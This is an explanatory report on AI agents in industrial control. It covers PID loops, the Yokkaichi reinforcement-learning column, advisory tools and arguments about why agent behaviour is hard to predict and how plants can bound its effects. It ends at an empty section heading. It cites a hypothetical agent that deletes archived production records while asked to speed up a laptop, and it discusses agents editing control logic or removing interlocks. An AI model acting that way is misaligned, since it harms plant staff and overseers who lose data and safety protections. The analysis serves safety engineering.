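# Autonomous AI agents in industrial control: why their behaviour is hard to predict and how it can be bounded

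## Industrial control and the agents now entering it

Industrial control is the automatic regulation of physical processes, such as the temperature in a chemical reactor, the pressure in a gas pipeline or the chlorine in a town's water. Engineers call the computers and devices that monitor or control these processes operational technology (OT), to distinguish them from office information technology. For decades, OT has mostly followed rules that engineers wrote in advance. Companies are now connecting it to AI agents, which are programs that use an AI model to choose and carry out their own sequence of actions toward a goal. Some agents only read data or give advice. Others can write control code or change a process's operating conditions, so a choice that nobody foresaw can open a valve or stop a pump. How much harm such a choice could do depends on what the agent can access.

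### From a thermostat to a plant

A heated room contains all the parts of a control loop. A sensor on the wall measures the temperature. The occupant picks a setpoint, the temperature the controller should hold, say 20°C. The controller subtracts the measured temperature from the setpoint, and if the room is too cold, it opens a valve that lets hot water into the radiator. The room warms, the sensor registers the change, and the controller closes the valve a little. Engineers call the loop closed because the result of each action comes back as the next measurement. In a wider sense, closed-loop control is any arrangement in which software acts on a process and responds to the result with no person in between.

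A cheap thermostat only switches the heat on and off. Most industrial loops use proportional-integral-derivative (PID) control, which calculates how far to open the valve, *u*, from the error *e*, the setpoint minus the measurement:

*u*(*t*) = *K*p · *e*(*t*) + *K*i · ∫ *e*(*t*) d*t* + *K*d · d*e*(*t*)/d*t*

The first term responds to the present error, the second to the accumulated error, and the third to how fast the error is changing. An engineer tunes the three constants. PID control works poorly when several outside disturbances occur at once or the target keeps moving, and operators then have to take over by hand. Yokogawa (2022), a Japanese maker of control systems, noted this when it tested an alternative. Many plants add a layer called advanced process control (APC), which uses a mathematical model to predict how the process will respond and passes setpoints down to the PID loops.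 APC also works poorly in some conditions, such as when the raw material changes greatly or the machinery is changed.

The controller in a plant is often a programmable logic controller (PLC), an industrial computer that reads its sensors, runs its control logic, drives the equipment and repeats the cycle. The control logic is the program that decides how equipment responds to readings and commands. IEC 61131-3 is the international standard that defines the languages for writing it. Larger plants tend to use a distributed control system (DCS), a network of controllers that operators manage as one. AZoRobotics' *Yokogawa to Release OpreX Universal Autonomous Control System R1.01, an All-new PLC* (2026) reports that Yokogawa alone has supplied about 31,000 of its CENTUM DCSs, in 120 countries. Supervisory control is the layer of software above the controllers. It gathers readings from many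 of them, shows the readings to operators on screens and sends setpoints and commands back to the controllers.

Two further parts help prevent accidents. An interlock is a fixed rule that blocks an action or stops equipment when a dangerous condition is present. In a boiler house, an interlock might keep the burner from lighting unless the water pump is running. A safety instrumented system has its own sensors, logic, and valves or switches, and its only task is to bring the process to a safe state, a condition in which the plant can stay without harm. In the boiler house, this could be a separate pressure switch that cuts off the fuel whatever the thermostat is doing. Because the safety system is separate, it keeps working when the ordinary controls fail or when an AI makes a mistake, as long as the AI has no route into it.

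Engineers commonly sort this equipment with the Purdue Model, which divides a company's networks into levels, from the machinery at the bottom to the business offices at the top. *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), by the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and eight other agencies, representing seven countries in all, lists typical uses of AI at each level.

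| Purdue level | What sits there | Uses of AI that CISA lists |
|---|---|---|
| 0: field devices | Sensors, valves, motors | A source of data for training models |
| 1: local controllers | PLCs and similar devices | Small pre-trained models that spot anomalies, balance loads or maintain a known safe state |
| 2: local supervision | Supervisory control, DCSs, operators' screens | Models that detect early signs of equipment trouble and alert operators |
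| 3: site-wide supervision | Production-management systems, databases of past readings | Predicting maintenance needs, recommendations to operators |
| 4 and 5: business networks | Office and company-wide systems | Agents and language models for business processes, analysis of plant data |

At the end of 2025, the agencies placed language models mostly in the offices, perhaps working on data exported from the plant, and predictive models at the lower levels. But a program's level describes only where it runs. A program on a business network with a working login for the supervisory system can act two levels below its own.

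### Fixed logic, learned controllers and agents

In fixed logic, an engineer has written every rule, such as "if the tank is 90% full, close the inlet valve." A large program can still surprise its author, but engineers can read its rules, and the same inputs in the same internal state give the same output. Thermostats, PID loops and nearly all interlocks work this way.

A learned controller uses a rule produced by training instead of a written one. In reinforcement learning, a program tries out actions, usually on a simulator, receives a numerical reward for each result, and adjusts itself to collect more reward. The result is a policy, a mapping from sensor readings to actions. The designers write the reward and choose the controller's outputs, but they do not write the policy, which may combine valve movements in ways that no operator has tried. The controller still cannot take new kinds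 of action. If its outputs are two valve positions, it can only move those two valves.

An AI agent is typically a large language model, which takes in and produces text, connected to tools such as a database query, a simulator, a code editor and perhaps an interface that writes setpoints. Suppose an engineer asks an agent to cut steam use in a unit without hurting product quality. The agent might search past readings, look up a manual, draft a change, simulate it and drop the plan if the results are poor. No one specifies these steps in advance, and the agent can affect anything its tools and logins let it reach.

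Vendors blur the distinction between learned controllers and agents that can choose their own tools. Yokogawa (2025) uses "AI agents" for reinforcement-learning controllers with fixed outputs. CISA defines an agent as software that processes data, makes decisions and starts autonomous actions, which is broad enough to include these systems, but they are still learned controllers. The distinction matters when citing safety records, because four years of safe operation by a program that moves two valves is little evidence that a program able to choose its own tools will be safe.

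### What the plant lets an agent do

An agent's capability and its authority are separate. *Industrial Agentic AI* (Ren, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of language-model agents in manufacturing, ranks agents on five levels of capability, from an assistant that looks up documents to a system that improves itself. But a weak agent that can write to a controller may do more damage than a strong one that can only read. Authority is better graded by what the plant's systems let the agent do, in four steps: reading data, recommending actions, changing setpoints and changing control logic.

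An agent that can only *read data* cannot directly operate equipment, provided the connection really carries data one way. Its errors can still affect the plant through the people who rely on it. If it summarizes the night's readings wrongly, a technician may go to the wrong pump, or a supervisor may conclude that nothing needs attention.

Once an agent can *recommend*, it proposes actions for an operator to carry out. It influences which option the operator considers first and which ones the operator does not consider at all. Whether a bad recommendation does harm depends on how well the operator can check it in the time available.

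An agent with authority to *change setpoints* acts on the process itself. The control logic still determines how the valves respond and the interlocks still apply, but the agent chooses the values the process is driven towards. It can change them at any hour, and can change many at once. Changing many at once is a risk because setpoints that are each acceptable alone can together put the plant outside its operating envelope, the set of conditions within which engineers have judged it safe to run. Some learned controllers skip the setpoint and write the valve position directly. Yokogawa treats this as a separate category from AI that suggests target values and AI that enters them. This report groups it with setpoint changes because it leaves the control logic unchanged, although there is one less layer of ordinary regulation between the software and the valve.

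*Changing control logic* alters how the equipment responds from then on. The new code keeps running even after someone disconnects the agent, and a faulty line can go unnoticed for months until a rare condition triggers it. Where an interlock is part of the program in the same PLC, an agent that can edit the program can remove the interlock. In the boiler house, it could delete the rule about the pump, leaving the separate pressure switch as the remaining protection.

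An agent can have authority that managers never approved. *Ready or Not, AI Agents Are Here for OT*, an undated opinion piece in Manufacturing Business Technology, accepts that most plants have not formally deployed agents in OT, but points out that an agent on an engineer's laptop works inside that engineer's logged-in session. If the engineer can open the configuration screens, so can the agent. In one of the article's hypothetical examples, an engineer asks an agent to make a laptop run faster, and the agent deletes some large, idle files that turn out to be archived production records on a shared drive. The article gives no count of such incidents. But because the agent needs only the engineer's existing access, a plant could have an agent able to change control logic without anyone having decided that it should.

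### AI in direct control: the Yokkaichi column

The fullest public record of AI running part of a chemical plant concerns a single distillation column in Yokkaichi, Japan. The chemical company JSR owned the plant at the time of the first trial, and ENEOS Materials later took it over. The column separates butadiene, a raw material for synthetic rubber, from substances that boil at nearly the same temperature. Staff wanted to keep the column's liquid level steady while heating it with as much waste heat as possible to save steam. Rain or snow could upset this balance by suddenly changing the air temperature. PID and APC had not been able to maintain it, so operators adjusted two valves by hand about every 15 minutes, according to Control Global's *How ENEOS put reinforcement learning in control of a chemical plant*.

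Yokogawa and the Nara Institute of Science and Technology developed Factorial Kernel Dynamic Policy Programming (FKDPP), a reinforcement-learning algorithm that needs relatively few learning trials, in 2018. Work at the plant began in August 2020. Engineers built a simulator of the column and trained the algorithm only on that. They then tested the resulting controller against live data and past operating data, including periods when something had gone wrong, and asked veteran operators whether its instructions made sense. They retrained it when its behaviour was hard to explain or the energy saving was unclear. For the next six months, the controller only recommended values, and operators reviewed them and typed in the ones they accepted.

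The controller then took direct control for 35 days without a break, from 17 January to 21 February 2022. Yoshiro Sakura, a manager at ENEOS Materials, told a Yokogawa conference in 2026 that the run had needed no manual takeover and had made no off-specification product. The trial resumed after a maintenance shutdown and continued for about a year, during which the outdoor temperature varied by about 40°C. Yokogawa (2023) then announced that ENEOS Materials had formally adopted the controller, and reported that it used 40% less steam than manual control. That figure covers only the steam used to maintain the liquid level, not the plant's total steam use. According to Sakura, the controller has been in routine use for more than four years with no problems traceable to the model.

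Rule-based limits constrained the controller throughout. The existing alarms, interlocks and safety systems stayed on, and operators could switch the AI off and return to ordinary control. In Sakura's words, "the AI model was never the only safety barrier". In Yokogawa's *"A world's first" is now routine*, plant staff recall that operators rang a colleague several times during the 35 days to ask whether they could stop the AI, because it was using the valves in ways they had not thought of. The people who knew the column best could not anticipate the controller's moves, yet the column ran well. Operation can be safe even when people cannot predict each action, at least when the actions are two valve positions inside fixed limits.

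All of this evidence comes from the seller and the customer, and Yokogawa sponsored the conference report. The 2023 announcement says the same control model could stay in use after the plant was modified during a shutdown, and presents this as a sign of robustness. That is hard to reconcile with the staff's account, in which a new version started up after the shutdown in spring 2022, though the two may refer to different occasions. The long run of stable operation is still better supported than the claim that the controller needs no rework when the plant changes.

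The method has since spread to a larger site. In October 2025 Yokogawa announced that several coordinated FKDPP controllers were directly running acid gas removal, the step that strips corrosive gases out of natural gas, at the Fadhili plant of the Saudi oil company Aramco. Initial results showed a 10% to 15% reduction in the use of steam and amine (the solvent that absorbs the gases) and about 5% in electricity, with a detailed evaluation still under way. Google has also let a learned system run the cooling in its data centres. AI control is also starting to be sold as a standard product feature. Yokogawa's Japanese-language release *「AI制御」に対応し「AI推定」機能を搭載した「CENTUM R7.02」を開発・発売* (2026) announces a version of CENTUM that includes AI functions as standard, on sale from 19 November 2026.

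### Advisory tools and trials

Many industrial AI systems only make recommendations. Evonik, the German chemicals group, described one in November 2026. Its Oxeno business uses a system called COMPAS at Marl in Germany and Antwerp in Belgium, where one of the products is 1-butene, another chemical that takes a lot of energy to separate from similar ones. The developers simulated more than a million operating scenarios with a physical model of the process, then trained fast AI models to reproduce the results. COMPAS reads live data and within seconds suggests an efficient way to run the plant, but the operator makes the decision. Steam use per unit of product fell by around 6% in the first applications. Part of the saving comes from running closer to the limits of the product specification than operators used to, so even an advisory tool can change how much margin a plant has.

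COMPAS is a learned model rather than an agent, but products sold as agents are now arriving in the same advisory role. The Texas company ControlRooms launched four in September 2026 that look for anomalies across thousands of instruments and help staff resolve them, according to Chemical Online's *ControlRooms Unveils First Agentic Troubleshooting System For Chemical & Energy Operations*. On 1 December the American automation company Emerson announced that it was adding agent features to its software for chemical processes, as Cassels (2026) reported in *Emerson adds AI agents to engineering, production software*. Neither announcement shows what any plant has allowed the software to do.

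Honeywell (2026) introduced Experion Cognition in June as a control-room platform that makes "automated decisions" as well as recommendations, after a live proof of concept at Borouge International's petrochemical complex in Ruwais, United Arab Emirates. Hydrocarbon Engineering's *Honeywell introduces Experion Cognition for Borouge International* describes AI models that act on the operator's behalf to help resolve anomalies. ChemXplore's *Honeywell launches Experion Cognition for autonomous control rooms at Borouge Ruwais* reports that a related Honeywell tool predicted alarms five to ten minutes ahead on average in pilots, and that the company planned a commercial release for the third quarter of 2026. Experion Cognition may be the nearest thing to an agent with authority over a running process plant. But "AI-powered agents" could mean a language model that plans or a set of narrower learned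 models, and "automated decisions" could mean anything from silencing an alarm to moving a setpoint. Honeywell claimed only the potential for large efficiency gains.

The description of a Chinese project is similarly vague. The control-system maker SUPCON is working with Jingbo Petrochemical on a plant that uses SUPCON's TPT, a large model for time-series data (readings in order of time). The headline of PR Newswire's *中控技术TPT获人民日报报道 赋能京博石化迈向AI驱动自主运行* (2026) describes the plant as moving "toward" autonomous operation, which doesn't establish that it already runs autonomously.

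Research is at a comparable stage. Ren and colleagues judge that industrial uses of language-model agents are still early and often rely on predefined workflows, and that existing methods remain limited in process decision-making and control. A predefined workflow removes much of an agent's autonomy and much of what makes its behaviour hard to predict. *little m* (Li, 2026) presents an agent that turns messy plant specifications into mathematical models for process control. On 50 test scenarios, it did substantially better than general-purpose language models. The tests graded how well it formulated the models, but not whether the models were physically valid or how a plant would run on them.

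Public evidence is even thinner for power. Robert M. Lee, chief executive of the industrial security company Dragos, wrote in the World Economic Forum's *Critical infrastructure is racing to adopt AI. Why visibility must come first* (2026) that early adopters are moving AI from supporting roles into the control loop, and that some are "exploring" agents in battery, solar and wind farms and in mining. Lee is well placed to know, but he also sells monitoring for such systems, and "exploring" could mean anything from early planning to a live connection. In *Trusted Control Is the Foundation for AI in Power Generation* (Larson, 2026), Siemens Energy executive Mark Robens said in an interview that trusted control is a condition for AI in power plants. That is an opinion about what should come first, not a report of a deployment. None of these accounts mentions water utilities, but absence from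 vendors' announcements is weak evidence either way.

There is little clear public evidence of a language-model agent changing setpoints or control logic unattended in a running plant, though companies may have undisclosed cases. But *AI Agents Navigate Unfamiliar OT Systems and Move Equipment in Minutes* (Townsend, 2026) describes an October 2026 laboratory test by the consultancy Booz Allen in which AI agents were able to operate industrial equipment that was unfamiliar to them.

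## What it means to predict an agent, and the argument that we cannot

If an agent can operate equipment it has never encountered, a plant's engineers will want to know what it will do. In a 2025 essay for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), Vincent Boulanin, Alexander Blanchard and Diego Lopes da Silva explain why this is hard to predict. Older autonomous systems followed known rules, which made them relatively predictable. Today's agents run on language models and reinforcement learning, whose workings are hard to observe, and the same input does not always give the same output. This makes it difficult to tell what series of actions an agent will choose to reach its goal. Boulanin and his colleagues list critical infrastructure among the places where the consequences could be serious.

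That claim is about the agent's actions. An engineer may care more about whether a tank overflows, which may be predictable even when the actions are not.

### Actions, results and rates of harm

Suppose an engineer leaves an agent in charge of a distillation column overnight, with permission to change setpoints and an instruction to use less steam. The engineer might try to predict the agent's *next action*, such as whether it will lower the heating setpoint or look up last week's readings. It is harder to predict the *whole course of action*, meaning every query, calculation and setpoint change until morning. The engineer might also try to predict the *physical result*, which is what happens to the column's pressure, liquid level and product quality, or the *rate of harm*, which is how often the column would leave its operating envelope over many such nights.

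Being good at one of these predictions does not make someone good at the others. If the engineer can guess each action correctly 95% of the time, and the errors are independent, the chance of correctly guessing all 40 actions in a run is 0.95⁴⁰, or about 13%. The result may still be easy to predict if nearly all the likely runs end with the column steady. An insurer can know the rate of harm fairly well without being able to make a useful prediction about a particular night.

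Predictability also depends on who is predicting, and with what. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* (2023) builds this into a definition of unpredictability, *Q*:

*Q* = min over *p̂* in *F*b of E[ *S*( *p̂*(*V* | *H*), *v* ) ]

Here *V* is the outcome of interest, such as whether the column stays within its envelope, and *H* is everything known beforehand. A forecasting method *p̂* turns *H* into probabilities for *V*. The penalty *S* measures how far the forecast was from the actual outcome *v*. *F*b is the set of forecasting methods that someone can use with a budget *b* of data, time and computing power. *Q* is the average penalty for the best method in *F*b. A bigger budget can lower *Q*, but not below a minimum set by chance. For a coin that lands heads 70% of the time, the best forecast is 70%, and its average squared error is 0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7² = 0.21, however long anyone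 studies the coin.

The definition concerns outcomes, and the paper considers forecasting every step impractical and perhaps unnecessary. It illustrates this with six imaginary self-driving systems that perform equally well on average. One has trouble on winding roads and another in fog, so a passenger with a map or a weather report can tell when not to travel. Two others fail in no simple pattern, which makes the same average much less useful. The paper calls the conditions in which people can expect a system to work the system's "validity envelope".

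### Determinism, explanation, reliability and control

A deterministic system, which always gives the same output for the same input and internal state, can still be unpredictable. For example, a program might take today's date, scramble the digits a billion times by a fixed but complicated rule, and print the last digit. Nothing in it is random, but if the rule allows no shortcut, the only way to learn the output is to run the program.

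Removing the randomness from an agent's model would not, by itself, make the agent predictable. An engineer could run a copy of a deterministic agent first, but the copy would need exactly the inputs that the real agent will receive, including sensor readings that do not exist yet. Small differences in those inputs can matter a great deal. AI Impacts, a research group, gives the example of a pinball bouncing between disks. Uncertainty about the ball's position grows about fivefold with each bounce, so an error the size of an atom becomes as large as a disk after 12 bounces.

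A noisy thermostat is the opposite case. Its sensor jitters at random and people come and go, so nobody can predict the minute the heating will switch on. But we can predict that the room will stay within two degrees of the setpoint, because each deviation triggers a correction that shrinks the error, whereas in pinball errors multiply. This forecast depends on the heating being strong enough, and it fails if someone leaves a window open in January.

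Explainability is a separate property. NIST's *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), part of the US standards institute's guidance on AI, defines it as a representation of the mechanisms by which a system operates. Holland Michel (2020), in *The Black Box, Unlocked*, a study of military AI, separates the demand that AI do what people expect from the demand that it do so for intelligible reasons. A system can meet either demand without meeting the other. Physics completely explains the pinball's motion but does not let anyone forecast it. At Yokkaichi, staff could count on a steady liquid level even though the controller's use of the valves puzzled them.

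Reliability, in the standard that NIST quotes, means performing as required, without failure, for a given time and under given conditions. A pump controller that stops working whenever the temperature falls below freezing is unreliable but predictable, and its operators can plan around it. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, instead count predictability as one part of reliability, and define it as how well an agent's stated confidence matches its success. An agent whose confidence is accurate could hand over to a person when it is likely to fail. They argue that an agent which succeeds at 90% of its tasks and fails unpredictably at the rest may be a useful assistant but unacceptable when working alone.

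Controllability means that someone can stop or redirect a system. A learner driver is unpredictable, but an instructor with a second brake pedal can stop the car. A runaway chemical reaction may be perfectly predictable but too far along to stop. The international vocabulary standard, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence concepts and terminology* (2022), has separate entries for reliability, controllability, explainability and predictability.

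### Vingean uncertainty

A strong chess player's win is often foreseeable even when the moves are not. *Belief in Intelligence*, a 2008 essay by the AI safety theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, discusses this. A weak player guessing the next move of Garry Kasparov, a former world chess champion, would make the same guess for an ordinary grandmaster in the same position. Believing that Kasparov is the better player changes only the forecast of who wins. Similarly, a passenger whose friend is driving through an unfamiliar city may be unable to predict a single turn, yet can be confident of reaching the airport just by knowing that the friend wants to get there and is able to. A reader commented below the essay that the results of all control systems, including thermostats, are predictable in this way because the system picks whichever actions will produce them.

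When a system is better than people at something, people become less sure of its actions and more sure of the outcome. *Vingean uncertainty*, an entry in the online AI safety reference Arbital, names this state of mind after the novelist Vernor Vinge, who wrote about how hard it is to portray characters more intelligent than their author. Anyone who could predict every move of Deep Blue, the IBM chess program that beat Kasparov, could play as well as it did by making those moves.

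The entry uses a thought experiment to show that this uncertainty differs from randomness. A spectator assigns a probability to each move that Deep Blue might make next. A second program, RandomBlue, picks its moves at random with those probabilities. The spectator then has the same forecast of the next move for both programs, but expects Deep Blue to win and RandomBlue to lose. An unlikely move from Deep Blue suggests that it has found something the spectator missed, while an unlikely move from RandomBlue is probably a blunder. The spectator therefore forecasts the result from knowing what Deep Blue is trying to do and how good it is at doing it, not from adding up forecasts of the moves.

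Yudkowsky's account establishes that people can be ignorant of a system's actions and still justifiably confident about the result. That confidence is less reassuring in a plant than in chess, where a player only needs to win and the rules exclude most other consequences. The agent running the column has been instructed to reduce steam use. If it is skilled, the engineer can expect steam use to fall, but that implies nothing about the pressure, the product or the wear on a valve. If it is unskilled, even the reduction in steam use is uncertain. Arbital also notes an exception for very simple, closed domains, where people may already know the best play and a superior system therefore cannot surprise them. Controlling a single loop with one valve comes close to this exception, but giving an agent a code editor does not.

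### Yampolskiy's proof

In *Unpredictability of AI* (2019), Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, sets out to prove that our ability to predict AI is limited. He defines unpredictability as our inability to "precisely and consistently predict" the specific actions an intelligent system will take, even if we know its final goals. His proof is by contradiction. If a person could accurately predict the decisions of a superintelligence, a system smarter than any person, that person could make the same decisions and so would be as smart as the superintelligence. This contradicts the definition of a superintelligence, so Yampolskiy concludes that nobody can make such predictions.

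The proof is narrower than the paper's title because, by definition, it covers only systems smarter than every person. An agent that outperforms its operators at some tasks but makes elementary mistakes at others falls outside the proof, though it may still be hard to predict. Yampolskiy quotes a passage from Arbital explaining that a system less competent than a person can surprise people by searching among options that people handle badly. The Yokkaichi controller, which has only two valves to move, is an example.

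It is also open to question whether predicting a system's decisions requires being as smart as the system. Someone with a copy of the system, the same inputs and a fast computer could predict its decisions by running the copy, even if they couldn't work them out alone. And someone who can't predict every decision may still predict many of them, just as a beginner can often tell when a chess grandmaster is about to recapture a queen.

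Yampolskiy concedes that better-than-random statistical prediction remains possible, and that people can usually foresee a system's overall behaviour without knowing the intermediate steps. The paper also cites work by Israeli and Goldenfeld on simple simulated systems whose large-scale behaviour can sometimes be predicted, even though their details can't be calculated without running them. At most, then, the proof rules out reliably forecasting a superintelligence's whole course of action, but leaves open forecasts of the physical result and the rate of harm. Yampolskiy nevertheless concludes that unpredictability makes "100% safe AI" impossible. That conclusion also requires at least one of the actions open to the system to be dangerous, because otherwise the system would be safe whichever action it took.

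### The argument for industrial agents

A more modest argument applies to agents in plants, and it does not require them to be smarter than anyone. It has five premises:

1. The same agent may act differently in near-identical situations.
2. It may reach its goal by means that nobody intended.
3. If it writes code or changes operating conditions, it alters the system that engineers analysed.
4. Testing cannot show the very low failure rates that hazardous plants require.
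5. Physical harm can be fast and irreversible.

The conclusion is that the safety of the plant should not rest on predicting the agent.

Rabanser and colleagues gave agents the same tasks repeatedly and measured how much their behaviour varied between runs. This variation limits how well we can predict what an agent will do, and SIPRI's essay relies heavily on it. But the essay's argument would hold even for a deterministic agent, because it would still receive inputs that nobody had tested.

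If an agent can reach its goal by unintended means, the engineer can no longer reason from that goal to an acceptable result, which undermines the kind of confidence Yudkowsky describes. Yampolskiy asserts that the great majority of paths to any desirable state are unsafe. He offers no way of counting the paths, but his argument holds if there are even a few dangerous ones that the agent could find.

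An agent that changes a plant's code or conditions can also invalidate an analysis that was correct when it was made. In *A Reference Architecture for Autonomous Networks*, a paper on telecommunications, Sifakis, Li and colleagues (2025) contrast thermostats and lifts with chess programs. Engineers can work out in advance every interaction between a thermostat and its surroundings, but this is practically impossible for chess. For autonomous systems in complex environments, they consider it impractical to analyse every cause of risk during design. They add that automatic updates to critical software in autonomous vehicles already break the rule that a certified product must stay unmodified. An agent that rewrites a plant's control logic could break the same rule every night.

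Testing is difficult because the failures that matter most are rare. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) describes most agent failures as benign and a few as catastrophic, so a good average may conceal the catastrophic ones. Rabanser and colleagues keep safety out of their overall reliability score because an agent that behaves safely 99% of the time and causes a catastrophe 1% of the time would look good on average. When office software fails, a company can often restore a backup and learn from the failure. A plant can't undo the rupture of a vessel, and if the vessel ruptures within seconds, nobody has time to intervene.

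The argument depends most on its premises about testing and physical harm. If a test could show that an agent would cause a serious accident less than once in 100,000 years, its odd choices would hardly matter. If operators could undo every mistake, they could learn the rate of harm from experience. The argument shows that a forecast of an agent's behaviour is a poor basis for safety, but not that any particular agent is dangerous. Sifakis and colleagues go further and call it "unthinkable" to integrate AI systems into autonomous industrial systems, because those systems are so critical. That is too sweeping, since the controller at Yokkaichi has run well inside fixed limits without anyone predicting its every move.

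### Bounding effects without predicting actions

To predict an agent is to forecast which of its possible actions it will take, or what will come of them. To bound its effects is to show that the plant will stay within stated conditions whichever actions it takes. If *x* is the plant's present state, *A* the set of actions open to the agent, *D* the set of disturbances to allow for and *S* the set of acceptable states, the requirement is:

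for every *x* in *S*, every *a* in *A* and every *d* in *D*, the next state *f*(*x*, *a*, *d*) is also in *S*

If the plant starts in an acceptable state, it remains in one. This condition does not refer to the agent's reasoning. Arbital's *Vinge's Principle* makes a related point about agents that design other agents. A designer has to approve a successor without knowing its exact outputs, so the outputs should appear only inside "quantifiers", which are logical phrases such as "for every action". *Cognitive uncontainability* (Yudkowsky, 2015) gives the example of a beginner playing a modern chess program. The beginner cannot imagine everything the program might do on the board, but knows that it will not knock the board over.

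A plant can have the same kind of assurance. Suppose a tank's only source is a pump that can deliver at most 10 cubic metres of water an hour, and an overflow pipe can carry 12 cubic metres an hour to a safe basin. Whatever the agent tells the pump to do, water will not spill over the tank's rim. An engineer can establish this by checking the pump and the pipe. This is still a prediction, but it is about equipment, which is much better understood than the agent.

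The assurance covers only the harm that the engineer considered. The agent could still run the tank dry and damage another pump downstream. The calculation also fails if the list of actions is incomplete, for example because the agent has a forgotten login that opens a second inlet. A limit written in code gives no assurance against an agent that can edit that code. A bound also depends on the equipment that enforces it, and pipes can clog. A strict limit may also rule out profitable operation, since some of the savings from AI, as with Evonik's advisory system, come from running the plant closer to its limits.

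### Human operators are unpredictable too

The strongest general objection is that people are also unpredictable, yet plants run safely with them, so unpredictability alone should not rule out an agent. Operators improvise, misread screens and skip steps when they are tired. Sifakis and colleagues say that the engineers who run telecommunications networks will inevitably make mistakes. No test could show that an operator will make a dangerous error less than once in a million shifts, either.

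This is a good reply to anyone who demands that an agent be predictable before it is allowed to control equipment. But plants do not achieve safety by predicting their operators. Their designers assume that someone will eventually open the wrong valve, so they install interlocks, relief valves and safety instrumented systems. The human case therefore supports basing safety on something other than prediction, but it does not show whether protections designed around human mistakes are adequate for an agent's mistakes.

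One reason to doubt that we can predict an agent is its speed. Operators at Yokkaichi used to adjust the valves about every 15 minutes, which gave a colleague time to notice a strange choice. An agent might make dozens of changes in a minute. SIPRI's essay gives the example of the 2010 "flash crash", in which trading algorithms reacting to one another contributed to a 15-minute collapse of the US stock market, at a cost the essay puts at about $1 trillion. Share prices recovered most of their losses that day, but a damaged reactor would stay damaged. Speed is the easiest difference to remove, however, because engineers can limit how often and how far an agent may move a setpoint.

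Licensing is harder to reproduce. Nuclear reactor operators in the United States hold individual licences, and many water and grid operators need certificates, though chemical plants often qualify their own staff. An examination can cover only a few situations, but it is informative because examiners know roughly how people's abilities go together. Someone who handles ten emergencies sensibly will probably not do something absurd in the eleventh. Examiners have much less basis for assuming this about an AI model, which may pass a difficult test and then make a mistake that no trained person would make. A supplier can also replace the model with an updated version, which may not behave like the one that passed.

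Copies of one model may also fail together. Suppose an operator makes a dangerous error in one case out of 100, and a colleague checking the work misses one such error in 100. If their mistakes are independent, a dangerous error gets through in one case out of 10,000. If two copies of the same model do these jobs and share a blind spot, the figure could be close to one in 100. A model used in forty plants could make the same mistake in all of them during a cold spell. Human errors are not fully independent either, since a misleading display or a bad procedure can lead a whole shift to make the same mistake. Copies also have the advantages that engineers can run one through thousands of simulated emergencies and apply a correction to all of them at once. It is uncertain how closely their errors would coincide in plant control, but until there is good evidence, a second copy of the agent is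 a poor substitute for a second operator.

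## Why the same agent can act differently in the same situation

Suppose an engineer starts the overnight steam-saving agent twice from the same plant conditions, with the same instruction. On one run, it lowers the heating setpoint at once. On the other, it looks up last week's readings and then leaves the setpoint alone. SIPRI's essay attributes this kind of variation to agents being non-deterministic, but randomness is only one of the causes. Engineers can remove some of the other causes by fixing settings, but some will remain as long as the agent responds to a live plant.

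### Random sampling

A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. At each step it calculates a score *z* for every token in its vocabulary. Software then converts the scores into probabilities:

*p*i = exp(*z*i / *T*) / Σj exp(*z*j / *T*)

The temperature, *T*, controls how evenly the probability is spread. *The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026) gives the example of a customer-service agent choosing among four actions with scores of 2.5, 1.35, 1.0 and −1.0. At a temperature of 1, the agent looks up the customer's order 64% of the time, passes the case to a person 20% of the time, asks a question 14% of the time and refuses the request 2% of the time. At 0.5, it looks up the order 87% of the time.

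The software usually picks each token at random according to these probabilities and adds it to the text. The model calculates its next scores from the longer text, so one different token can change everything that follows. In an agent, some of the text is a command to a tool, and the tool's output becomes part of the model's next input. Two runs that first differ by one digit in a setpoint may soon be responding to different plant conditions.

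An operator who controls the settings can remove this randomness by setting the temperature to zero, so that the software always takes the highest-scoring token. The operator can also keep the random draws but make them repeatable. A deterministic program generates the draws from a starting number, called a seed, and the same seed always produces the same sequence. These settings are not always available. Rabanser and colleagues, for example, could not set the temperature for reasoning models, which write out their working before they answer.

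### Rounding and shared hardware

Even at a temperature of zero, the same request can produce different text. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), from the AI company Thinking Machines Lab, describes a test in which the company gave a large open model the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different responses. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 placed the physicist's birth in "Queens, New York" and 8 in "New York City".

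The cause is rounding, which can make the result of a calculation depend on the order of its steps. If a computer adds 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracts 10²⁰, it gets 0, because the 0.1 is lost when it rounds the first sum. If it subtracts 10²⁰ from 10²⁰ first and then adds 0.1, it gets 0.1. A server processes several users' requests together in a batch, and the size of the batch affects the order in which its chips add numbers. This changes the model's scores very slightly, which is enough to change which token it picks when the top two have almost the same score. The same batch always gives the same result, but a customer cannot control who else is using the server, so an agent's choice of setpoint could depend on how busy the server is.

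The number and type of chips running the model can also change its output, according to *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*. The effect is especially strong in reasoning models, where a tiny early difference can lead to a different chain of thought.

Engineers can prevent this by making the chips add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. When Thinking Machines Lab did so, all 1,000 answers were identical, but a job that normally took 26 seconds took 42, about 62% longer. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) reports that the developers of SGLang, a program for running language models, later reduced the overhead to about 34%. In the developers' own tests, described in LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025), 50 trials gave up to 18 different outputs in normal mode but always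 a single output in deterministic mode. *LLM-42* (2026) describes a method with less overhead, which checks only the requests that need repeatable output and redoes them where necessary.

A company that runs its own model can use these methods, but a customer of a shared cloud service usually depends on the supplier to use them. The methods are also far from universal. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy* (November 2026) still describes the belief that output is repeatable at temperature zero as common but false.

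### Inputs that never quite repeat

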